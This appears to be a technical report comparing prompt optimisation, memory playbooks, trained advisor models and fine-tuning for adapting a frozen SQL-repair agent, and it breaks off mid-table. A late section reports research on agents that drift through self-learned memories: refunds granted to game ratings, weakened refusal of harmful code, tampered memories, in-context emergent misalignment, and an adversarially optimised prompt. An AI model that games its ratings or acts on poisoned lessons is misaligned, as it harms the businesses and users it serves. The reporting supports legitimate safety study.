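# Adapting a Fixed Language-Model Agent with Generated Text: How It Compares with Fine-Tuning, Adapters and Value Learning

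## What stays fixed and what changes when an agent is adapted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build agents on these models. An agent works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database and reading the results. A general-purpose agent often lacks knowledge or skills that a particular job requires, such as knowing how a company names the columns in its database. Adapting the agent means giving it that knowledge or skill after the model's original training.

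The established way to adapt an agent is to train its model further. The alternative leaves the model unchanged and adds text to its input, written by a program or another model. This text can be instructions, lessons from earlier failures or advice on the task at hand. How far it can replace further training is disputed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) cites one comparison in which an automatic search for better instructions beat further training, and another, on an adversarial instruction-following task, in which further training won.

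### Tokens, weights and context

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the weights, which are the numbers inside the network (usually billions) set during training. They also depend on the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model.

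Ordinary use of a language model changes only its context. A lawyer and a programmer can use the same weights at the same time, and neither conversation changes them. A model whose weights stay unchanged during adaptation is called a frozen model. Its context has a hard limit, the context window, but quality tends to decline well before that limit. Anthropic describes models recalling details less accurately as the context grows. This is partly because the architecture relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. A paragraph of advice in the context may also help with one task but hinder the next.

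### The agent and its harness

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the context, sends it to the model and inspects the text that comes back. If that text contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the harness reaches a step limit.

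Authors disagree about what counts as the harness. For comparing methods of adaptation, a narrow definition works better, in which the harness is the code and the context is the text that the code gives the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness, including the context. That definition is reasonable for people who build whole products, but it would put a one-sentence lesson about a database and a rewritten control loop under the same name.

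The main example below is a hypothetical agent that repairs faulty queries for one retailer's database, written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In the task defined by *SWE-SQL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives a user's description of the problem, the database's schema (its tables and columns) and the faulty query, and must return a corrected query that passes a set of tests. At each step, the paper's agent writes down a thought, runs an SQL statement of its choice and reads what the database returns.

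The retailer's conventions can come from the deliberately awkward database of product reviews in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026). One table is called `g2_reviews`, and a column called `vrf` records whether a review is verified. Prices are stored in whole cents for electronics and in decimal dollars for everything else. An agent has to discover these conventions by inspecting the database.

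Suppose an analyst complains that a query for electronics under $50 returns almost nothing. The agent runs the query and sees the near-empty result. It asks for a few rows of the price column, finds values like 1999 and 24900, and works out that prices are stored in cents. It changes the condition from `price < 50` to `price < 5000`, runs the query again, gets a sensible list and submits. The attempt, from first step to submission, is one rollout.

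A reward is a number that scores the rollout. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a small agent of this kind on 44 repair tasks for one financial database, with at most five turns per attempt. Their reward is the share of test cases that the repaired query passes, so a partly correct repair receives some reward, but only a query that passes every case counts as a success. The grader also returns a short text, including any error message. This text can matter as much as the reward, because the agent can get an idea of what to fix from "column not found" but not from a score of 0.4.

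The next morning a second analyst asks a different question about the same tables, and an unadapted agent has to discover again that the amounts are in cents. Asawa and colleagues call such an agent stateless, because its behaviour depends only on the current task. A stateful agent also draws on earlier tasks, answers and rewards. In their test, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused, so knowing the tables' conventions raises its reward. Partway through the 40 questions, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, which makes some of what a stateful agent has learned wrong.

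### The agent as a policy

Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, has a compact notation for this. A policy is a rule that gives each possible course of action a probability. Write the agent as

π_θ(y | x, c)

which is the probability that it produces rollout y on task x, when its model has weights θ and the harness has supplied context c. For the retailer, x is the analyst's complaint with the schema and the faulty query. The context c might be a page of notes about the database, and y is the whole sequence of queries up to the submission.

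A rollout has many steps, and it helps to see them separately. If the model's outputs are a₁ to a_T and the database's replies are o₁, o₂ and so on, the model's share of the probability is a product with one factor per step:

p_θ(a₁ | x, c) × p_θ(a₂ | x, c, a₁, o₁) × … × p_θ(a_T | x, c, a₁, o₁, …, a_{T−1}, o_{T−1})

The full context is everything to the right of each bar, and it grows as the agent works. The symbol c is only the part that an adaptation method can write before the first step. Both θ and c appear in every factor, so a note about cents can influence any step of the repair, and the model also has to process that note at every step.

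Adapting the agent means raising its expected reward, the average of r(x, y) over its tasks x and its rollouts y on them. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, write this as a single objective J(θ, φ), where θ is the model's weights and φ is the adaptable text, and maximise it over both together. Most methods change either the weights or the text and keep the other fixed.

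### Four ways to adapt it

*Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that builds its own library of skills, points out that if θ is fixed, all adaptation must come from the input. This is true of the model's output probabilities, but a system can also draw several outputs and choose which one to act on. If we count this selection step, there are four places where the retailer's conventions could end up.

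The simplest thing to change is the text. A program changes c to some new c′ and leaves θ alone, so the agent becomes π_θ(y | x, c′). The text holds a few readable lines about the database: electronics prices are in cents, and `vrf` marks verified reviews. Anyone can check these lines and correct them after the migration.

Fine-tuning replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′. Developers either train the model on examples of good repairs or let it attempt repairs and reinforce those that earn reward. Training makes many small shifts in the weights. Together, these make `price < 5000` a more likely continuation than `price < 50` when the query concerns electronics, though nothing in θ′ resembles a sentence about cents.

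An adapter achieves a similar effect by leaving the original weights fixed and training only a small group of added parameters, Δ, that modify the model's computation. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, trains less than 1% of the parameters, according to *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The retailer's conventions would be as unreadable in Δ as before, but they would be in a separate file, so another company's agent could use the same model with a different file. An adapter can hold general skill as well as local knowledge. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 2,178 successful repairs from a dozen databases, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues kept updating one adapter on a single database as tasks arrived.

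The remaining way leaves both θ and c fixed. The harness samples N candidate repairs from the model and submits the one with the highest V(x, y), a learned estimate of the expected reward. Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2025), in *GradeSQL*, built a scorer like this for translating questions into SQL. They generated many candidate queries, ran each one, labelled it by whether its result matched that of the correct query, and trained a separate model to predict the label. For the retailer, the scorer would give a low score to any candidate that compares an electronics price with a plain dollar figure, but the model would still propose such candidates as often as before.

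| Way to adapt | What it stores | Where | Access to the agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the context c | Readable text | A file or database that the harness reads | Send text in, get text out |
| Change the weights θ | New values for the model's own weights | A new version of the model | The weights, or a training service run by whoever holds them |
| Add an adapter Δ | A small set of extra parameters | A separate file loaded with the model | Enough to train through the model and to run it with the adapter attached |
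| Choose outputs by a learned value V | The parameters of a scorer | Usually a second model | Several outputs per task; for a scorer that reads finished answers, their text is enough |

The division depends on what happens to the agent's own model, so other models can still be trained. Tritto and colleagues trained their scorer with LoRA. A developer can also train a context writer, a second model that only produces text for the frozen agent. That agent still counts as adapted through c, even though the writer's weights were updated. The methods can also be combined, and some of the most informative experiments change c and θ together.

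### What counts as generated context

Generated context is text that a model or a program writes to change how a frozen model behaves, as opposed to text a person writes for each task. Agents also receive plenty of text that doesn't come from any method of adaptation. OpenAI's internal data agent, which answers employees' questions from the company's own tables, uses both kinds. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* lists six layers of context, and The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes* explains what several of them hold. Experts write descriptions of what the tables mean and where they are misleading, which is hand-written prompting. The agent also searches Slack messages and shared documents for things like the official definition of a metric, which is document retrieval because the text was already written for another purpose.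 The generated context includes notes on the tables, which OpenAI's Codex writes and updates when the code behind a table changes, and corrections stored from past conversations.

These categories overlap. The model processes hand-written and generated prompts in the same way, and many prompts are a mix of the two, with an engineer drafting the text and a program revising it. Retrieved text can also be generated. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how systems that only looked up documents developed into memories that agents also write to. If the SQL agent saves a note about cents on Monday and a search retrieves it on Thursday, the note is both generated and retrieved. This report classifies text by its origin, so the note counts as generated context. So do the agent's old rollouts when they are replayed word for word, even though nobody has distilled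 a lesson from them. Jiang and colleagues instead class an updatable memory outside the model as one of the agent's tools, so much of what appears here as a change to c appears in their survey as tool adaptation.

The boundary between the context and the harness is the hardest to maintain, because the same rule can be put in either. A sentence in the context telling the agent to run a repaired query before submitting it makes that behaviour more probable, whereas three lines of code can enforce it by rejecting any submission without a preceding query. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) rewrote the policy parts of existing harness code (when to verify, when to retry, when to stop) as plain documents and left exact operations, such as running tests, in code. For one coding agent, 60,100 tokens of code materials became a 2,900-token document. On SWE-bench Verified,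 a benchmark of real software bugs, the agent solved 67% of tasks with the code version, 77% when it read the document as instructions, and 73% when a purpose-built runtime carried out the document.

That result comes from one model on a handful of benchmarks, and both text versions had the model read roughly eight times as many tokens as the code version did. Still, it shows that much of what a harness does can be written as text. Tiwari and colleagues allow for this by letting φ stand for prompts, tool definitions or the harness's own code. Here, c covers only text that the model reads, and changes to executed code count as changes to the harness. This definition is less general, but it gives c a plain meaning and separates gains from a better note from gains from a better loop.

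### Cost, access and range of behaviour

The retailer choosing among the four ways would want to compare their setup costs and their costs per query. A note takes little effort to write, but the model processes it in every rollout. Training has a large upfront cost, and a scorer needs several candidate repairs where one might have been enough. The retailer would also have to check what its access to the model allows. Many of the strongest models are closed, which means customers send and receive text through an interface called an API and have no access to the weights.

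The range of behaviour each method can produce is harder to determine. The cents convention is a fact that fits in a sentence, and a capable model can act on it at once. Other things the retailer might want are less like facts. If the model regularly fails at queries that join five tables, notes may not fix this, and a scorer may not help either if none of the model's outputs is correct.

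## How context is generated for a fixed model

A program can produce the retailer's note about cents in several ways. It can search for one prompt that works across all repair tasks, keep a record of the agent's attempts, or pass each task to a second model trained to write advice. In practice, these methods differ mainly in how often the text changes. The prompt stays the same once the search ends, the record grows after every task, and the second model writes new advice for each task.

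### Searching for one prompt

Prompt optimisation looks for the context c with the highest expected reward, using no more than B rollouts:

maximise over c: E[r(x, y)], where y comes from π_θ(y | x, c)

The limit B matters because every rollout requires model calls and often tool calls. *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets more from each rollout by having a language model read the error messages and other text feedback, then propose a change to the prompt.

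Before the search starts, the developer splits the example tasks into a feedback set, which supplies the lessons, and a validation set, which serves to compare prompts. The pool of candidates starts with one simple prompt. Each round then has five steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool.
2. The agent runs with that prompt on a small random batch of feedback tasks (three in the paper's experiments). GEPA keeps the rollouts, the rewards and any text from the grader.
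3. A language model reads the current prompt together with this material, works out in words what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The agent tries the same three tasks with the revised prompt. If the average reward doesn't rise, GEPA drops the revision.
5. If it does rise, the revision joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation task.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If a system makes several kinds of model call, each with its own prompt, GEPA revises one prompt per round, in rotation.

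In step 3, the reflecting model is instructed to collect niche facts about the domain, since the agent may not have them later, and to write down any general strategy that worked. This tends to produce long, specific prompts. For example, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the starting prompt for the system's second search was one line naming its inputs and output. GEPA's version was a page long and included advice to search for the wider region if the first article covered only a small parish. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the system's score rose from 38 to 69.

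### One round on the SQL agent

Suppose the retailer's starting prompt, P0, only instructs the agent to repair the query so that it resolves the complaint. GEPA draws three feedback tasks, two about electronics prices and one about review dates. The agent scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, an average of 0.4. The grader's feedback on the first task shows that the repaired query returned 3 rows instead of 212, and the rollout contains prices like 1999 and 24900. Given this evidence, the reflecting model adds a sentence to the prompt stating that the database stores prices in cents. With the new prompt, P1, the agent scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9 on the same tasks. GEPA adds P1 to the pool because the average has risen to 0.9.

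But P1 is partly wrong, because the retailer stores all other prices in dollars. Suppose that another round starting from P0 has produced P2, which explains that `vrf` marks verified reviews but leaves out prices. The scores on four validation tasks might look like this:

| Prompt | Electronics price | Book price | Verified reviews | Five-table join | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0: starting prompt | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.475 |
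| P1: "prices are in cents" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.425 |
| P2: explains `vrf` | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.65 |

GEPA finds the prompt or prompts with the top score on each task. P1 wins on electronics and P2 on verified reviews. P0 and P2 tie on book prices, and all three tie on the join. GEPA then removes any prompt if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. This removes P0, because P2 matches it or does better on every task and beats it on verified reviews. P1 and P2 remain and make up the Pareto frontier. A search that always continued from the prompt with the best average would build on P2 and abandon P1, losing the useful half of the discovery in P1.

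GEPA picks the next parent from the frontier at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt has the top score. P1 has the top score on two tasks and P2 on three, so P1 has a two-in-five chance of being picked despite having the worst average. If GEPA picks P1 and the next batch includes a query about books, the feedback can correct the rule to "cents for electronics, dollars for everything else".

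Agrawal and colleagues tested this way of choosing parents on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. It gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an older optimiser that searches over instructions and worked examples together, reached 58.7. GEPA also beat reinforcement learning on most of the tasks where the paper compared the two.

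An optional merge step worked less consistently. In systems with several prompts, it combines two candidates whose ancestors improved different prompts. It raised scores by about a point with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered them by about 2.5 points with Qwen3 8B.

Passing the three-task check in step 4 is weak evidence that a revision helps. If the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, a revision that changes nothing will beat its parent by luck about a third of the time. Scoring revisions on the larger validation set has to correct for this, and that scoring takes up most of GEPA's rollouts.

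### Replaying past attempts

The simplest way to keep experience is to store it without summarising it. After each task, the harness saves the rollout and its reward, and later puts some or all of the saved rollouts into the context. If the retailer's agent has already repaired one electronics query, the saved rollout contains the prices in cents, the changed condition and the successful submission. Replay doesn't use a reflecting model, so it avoids the mistakes such a model could make when drawing lessons from a rollout.

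*Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to build a raw memory and a distilled one from the same material. The agent makes four attempts at each training problem. The raw memory stores the problem, the attempts and the feedback on them. For the distilled memory, the same model reads all four attempts and writes one reusable lesson. For a new problem, the context contains similar old problems with either their attempts or their lessons.

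Raw attempts are long and include details that suited only the original task. According to the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026), agents tend strongly to follow successful attempts, so even a small change in circumstances can cause errors. For example, the retailer's agent might copy `price < 5000` into a query about books. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents generalised worse when the memory lacked relevant attempts or supplied poorly matched ones, and that they learned from their own failures in only some of the environments.

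Replay is still a useful baseline. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8 to compare several kinds of memory on five sets of tasks. The average normalised improvement was 0.063 for replaying the full history, 0.035 for replaying only a few selected attempts, 0.085 for ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, and 0.138 for a version of GEPA that learns as tasks arrive. Distilling therefore helped more than replay on average, but full replay beat ACE on two of the five sets. Full replay also made the agent worse on the set about politics, where ACE made no difference.

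### Playbooks and small edits

Systems that write down lessons existed before ACE. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) traces them to Reflexion, which stores written reflections on each attempt, and ExpeL, which extracts insights from many tasks and lets a model add, edit and vote on them. These systems produce a playbook, a document of lessons that grows as the agent works.

When a model is given a whole playbook and the latest attempt and asked for an updated version, it can discard most of the playbook and make the agent less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced ACE, calls this context collapse and gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. An earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had built up a playbook of 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy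 was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no playbook.

Full rewriting is risky because the model regenerates the whole document at every update, and a line stays only if the model reproduces it. If each line has a 98% chance of surviving one rewrite, its chance of surviving 60 is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Lines about rare situations probably do worse, because nothing in the latest attempt shows why they matter. If the last dozen queries were all about review dates, for example, the rule about cents seems unnecessary. The collapse on AppWorld was more sudden than this calculation suggests. In a single update, the model summarised the document when it should have copied it, and later updates could start only from the 122 tokens that remained.

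ACE avoids this by never asking a model to rewrite the whole document. Its playbook is a list of short bullets. Each has an identifier, a piece of content such as a strategy or a common mistake, and two counters for how often it has proved helpful or harmful. Three roles keep the list up to date:

- The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context, and notes which bullets helped and which misled it.
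- The Reflector reads the attempt and any feedback and extracts lessons, sometimes over several passes.
- The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed bullets.

Ordinary code then merges these bullets into the playbook by adding new ones, updating existing ones in place and removing near-duplicates. It leaves all other text unchanged. If the retailer's playbook contains the bullet "All prices are in cents", a failed query about books raises its "harmful" counter, and the Curator can limit the rule to electronics. The bullet about `vrf` stays the same however many updates follow.

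Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, so that the agent could not benefit from a stronger model's knowledge. The table gives their results when each method learned from training tasks before the test. The AppWorld column averages four completion rates. The finance column averages accuracy on FiNER, which tests labelling figures in company filings, and Formula, which tests calculating with them.

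| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Training examples placed in the context | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| MIPROv2 | not tested | 70.9 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, with correct answers for the training tasks | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

These are big gains over strong baselines. On AppWorld, most of the gain seems to come from the itemised playbook. A version with no separate Reflector and only one pass over the training tasks still scored 55.1, a gain of 12.7 points out of the full 17. The gains depend on the model and the task. With GPT-OSS-120B, ACE raised the AppWorld average by only 5.9 points, from 34.6 to 40.5, while GEPA reached 37.7. On BIRD-SQL, where the task is to translate questions into SQL and so is closest to the retailer's problem, ACE raised the score from 47.8 to 52.9 and GEPA raised it to 52.2. GEPA did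 slightly better than ACE on the moderate and hard questions.

ACE can also learn during the test, updating the playbook after each task. On AppWorld it scored 56.1 this way, or 59.5 if it began with a playbook from the training tasks, while Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9. Neither method had access to correct answers in these runs, but the agent could see whether its code ran. FiNER provides no such feedback, so without correct answers the Reflector had no sound basis for its lessons, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% as ACE learned.

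It is less clear how long a playbook should be. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models benefit from long, detailed contexts and can pick out what is relevant themselves, though they accept that HotpotQA often needs only brief instructions. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* agrees with them about context collapse but adds that a weak model must be given less context. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's procedure as one of many and searches over procedures as well as contexts. The contexts it produced ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so it is probably a mistake to always prefer long or short text.

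### Training a model to advise on each input

GEPA and ACE rely on the reflecting model's existing skill. A developer can instead train the model that writes the context. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Advisor Models. The advisor, a small open model, reads each task and writes advice about it, and a frozen agent then reads both the task and the advice. Training changes only the advisor's weights.

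Write the advisor as w_ω(c | x), the probability that a writer with weights ω produces advice c for task x. One step of training works like this:

1. The advisor writes several pieces of advice, c₁ to c_G, for the same task.
2. The frozen model attempts the task once with each, producing y₁ to y_G.
3. Each piece of advice receives the reward that the frozen model's attempt earned, r(x, y_i). Nobody grades the advice itself.
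4. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compares each reward with the average for the group and changes ω to make the better advice more likely.

The change to ω follows the direction

Σ_i (r_i − r̄) ∇_ω log w_ω(c_i | x)

where r̄ is the group's average reward. GRPO normally also divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose four pieces of advice for the retailer's agent lead to rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the first piece becomes more likely and the others less likely. The gradient involves only the advisor's probabilities. The frozen model affects the result through the reward alone, just as the database does, so the developer only has to send it text and read what comes back. The reward also gives no indication of which sentence in the advice helped, and the advisor has to find that out over many attempts.

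In the basic two-step arrangement, the advisor gives advice and the frozen model then answers. In a three-step version, the frozen model answers first, the advisor comments on the answer, and the frozen model revises it. When the frozen model is acting as an agent, the advisor reads its progress at intervals and adds more advice.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of specialised work. On a tax benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini calculated 64.8% of liabilities correctly by itself. Comments from an untrained advisor reduced this to 52.0%, and training the advisor raised it to 76.8%. GEPA, with equal access to the reward, reached 58.4%. The second test was translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. The score measures overlap with the correct translation, and a human expert scores 51.6.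 GEPA made no difference.

In the third test, the goal was to fix bugs in fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 61.2% of issues with or without the trained advisor, but the advisor reduced the average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4. The paper's abstract attributes this 24.6% reduction to Gemini 3 Pro, whose steps actually fell by about 17%. An untrained advisor reduced the number of steps by about as much, but the agent then resolved only 52.6% of issues. The test sets contained only 25 tax returns, 50 translations and 49 bugs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The advisors also helped stronger models that were not used to train them.

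The largest differences came from hidden preferences. In one task, five named users each wanted reviews of a particular length. The advisor, which could learn these lengths only through the reward, scored 0.94 out of 1. GEPA and a method that writes a profile of each user barely improved on the unadapted model. A prompt that listed every user's preference also fell short of the trained advisor, even though the five preferences fit in a few lines. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the frozen model has to find the right entry in such a list and then follow it, while the advisor gives it one instruction for the user in question. The advisor's starting instructions mentioned that length might matter. Without this hint, it reached the same score but needed 20 passes through the data rather than 5.

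The small advisor did not improve GPT-4o mini's results on a standard set of mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was already well prepared for these, and the advice apparently added nothing useful.

### Training a model to write one shared prompt

An advisor has to run on every query, but *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains a writer that only needs to run once per task. The writer, a 9-billion-parameter model, reads ten of the task model's attempts, each with a question, a response and a mark for whether the response was correct. It then writes a single prompt, which the task model uses for every later question.

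The training again uses GRPO, with the task model's accuracy as the reward. Singhal and colleagues first removed training questions whose outcome did not depend on the prompt, in some cases up to half of the data, because these questions can't help identify which prompt is better. They measured accuracy on the same ten questions that the writer had read, so a writer could earn some reward by including hints about those questions. Only the results on separate test questions show whether it learned anything more general.

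The trained writer did well on two of the three benchmarks. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the task model scored 51.6% with the trained writer's prompts, compared with 44.8% with prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts from Claude Opus 5, both far larger models. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the scores were 27.5%, 23.0% and 22.2%, in the same order. The trained writer also beat the prompt optimisers GEPA and TextGrad on both benchmarks, even though they used GPT-5.6 Sol to write their revisions.

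On PlanBench, which involves planning how to stack blocks, the trained writer scored 46.6%, below GEPA (50.8%), TextGrad (51.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (58.1%). Singhal and colleagues also tested their writers on JustLogic, a benchmark that none of the writers had trained on. The best writer scored 54.4%, against 65.5% for GEPA. So training can make a small model very good at writing prompts for the kind of task it practised on, but for other kinds of task, a search on the new task may still do better. All four benchmarks consist of single questions, and RLPE has not been tested on agents that work over many steps.

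### Inspecting and undoing what the text teaches

A common argument for using text is that people can read and remove it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an expert can find and delete an outdated or incorrect bullet. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes repeated fine-tuning for lacking reliable ways to roll back errors.

This is mostly right, but the advantage is narrower than it sounds, because a developer can also restore an earlier copy of a model's weights or unload an adapter. The developer can't easily use either method to remove one lesson and keep everything learned since. With a playbook, after a migration, the retailer can delete the rule about cents and leave the other bullets in place. Because θ never changed, restoring the old text also restores the old agent exactly.

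A trained advisor has less of this advantage. Anyone can read the advice it gives on a particular query, but the rule behind that advice is in the advisor's weights. If the advisor has learned that all prices are in cents, deleting one piece of advice won't stop it from giving the same advice on later queries.

Being able to delete a bad lesson also helps only if somebody notices it. ACE's accuracy is fairly robust to bad lessons, though they can also cause problems that task accuracy doesn't measure. When Zhang and colleagues had the Reflector produce a deliberately harmful lesson at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. The agent fell below its unadapted score only when the Reflector produced a harmful lesson at every step.

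Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing, then gave it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't show whether particular strategies caused the change or whether any long block of coding advice would have made the agent more compliant. In either case, someone checking the strategies for mistakes about software could have approved them all.

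In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings they received. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it was offering unjustified refunds. The agent had correctly learned that refunds lead to high ratings, but following that lesson helped its ratings rather than the business. Some memory systems count how many separate attempts support a lesson. This would not have helped here, because each further refund would have added to the count. The team found the cause by reading the logs, but finding it would have been much harder if the agent had learned the same habit through its weights.

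Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide independently brought refusals of harmful coding requests back up from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level. Outsiders can exploit the same weakness by tampering with stored memories, so that the agent later acts on lessons that did not come from its own experience.

Examples in the context can have even broader effects. Earlier work showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect without any training, in models from four families. With narrow harmful examples in their context, the models gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. Larger models were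 typically more susceptible, and an instruction to put safety first reduced the problem.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the effect spreads in susceptible models when the context presents harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presents them as evidence to consult. This may be a reason to prefer written lessons to raw replay, because a replayed attempt looks like behaviour to continue, whereas a written lesson can describe the same attempt as a mistake. A forum post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, reports that innocuous facts in the context can also shift a model's persona, though three of the datasets tested produced no shift.

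Even an attentive reader may misjudge how a piece of text will affect a model. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics without misstating the task. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction about how to format the answer. A reviewer would probably have dismissed the trivia as pointless but harmless, yet accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

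The opposite mistake is to credit a sensible instruction with a gain that came from chance. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when this is likely. Suppose that a developer tests N prompts on one question, with M answers for each, and that prompt n has a true success rate of p_n. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

(N − 1)/N² × Σ_n p_n(1 − p_n)/M + 1/N × Σ_n (p_n − p̄)²

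where p̄ is the average of the true success rates. The first part is luck in sampling the answers, and the second is the real difference between prompts. On a benchmark of precise formatting instructions, the second part was larger, so a search could tell good prompts from bad ones. On AIME, a mathematics competition, luck was larger. Adding more AIME questions didn't help, since different questions favoured different prompts and the differences averaged out.

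Gao and colleagues found that GEPA improved a small Qwen model on the formatting benchmark but not on AIME. In the GEPA paper, Agrawal and colleagues had reported that it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's AIME score from 49.3% to 59.3%. The difference in models may explain the different results. Part of the gain in the GEPA paper could also be noise, because the test had 30 questions, each answered five times, which gives each score a standard error of up to 4 points.

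Reading a prompt is especially uninformative when it contains only general exhortation. In one prompt, an RLPE writer forbids words such as "probably" and tells the model to trace every step and check its answer. Reading these instructions doesn't show which of them, if any, raises the score. Testing a line means removing it and rerunning the agent on enough tasks to outweigh the noise. The retailer could do this with its bullet about cents. If electronics repairs succeed just as often without it, the agent was probably already working out the convention from the price column.

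## Changing the model: full fine-tuning, LoRA and learned vectors

A note about cents affects the agent only while the note is in the context. To make the retailer's agent write `price < 5000` without a note, a developer has to change the numbers the model computes with. The model uses the same numbers for everything else it does, so training for one database can also change how the agent behaves on other work.

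### What a gradient update does

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's output improves. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. An update moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. To compute the gradient, the training software runs the model forwards to get its predictions and then works backwards through every layer.

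Suppose the agent has written `price <`, and the model gives `50` a probability of 0.60 and `5000` a probability of 0.02 (treating each number as one token). If a training example continues with `5000`, the loss for that token is −log 0.02, or about 3.9. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each token, and the gradient for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. The training step therefore pushes the score of `5000` up in proportion to 0.98 and the score of `50` down in proportion to 0.60. The backward pass turns these pushes into tiny changes across the network.

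This one example does not limit the change to electronics. If the training data contains no queries about books, the model may learn to multiply every price by 100, the same error as in GEPA's prompt P1.

### Learning from examples, rewards and feedback

Supervised fine-tuning uses finished examples of good work. Given a task x and a demonstrated repair y, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

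so every token of the demonstration becomes a target, as `5000` did above. For an agent, developers usually leave the database's replies out of the sum, because the model doesn't have to produce them. The model learns a lot from each example, but somebody has to supply the examples, and their style may be far from anything the model would have written itself.

Developers can also use GRPO, the method behind the trained advisors, on the agent's own model. It needs only a way to score attempts. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

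A_i = r_i − r̄

Suppose that four attempts at the electronics query pass these shares of the test cases, for an average of 0.4:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts electronics prices correctly | 1.0 | +0.6 | +1.52 |
| Converts every price, including books | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| Leaves `price < 50` unchanged | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.76 |
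| Misspells a column, so the query fails | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.02 |

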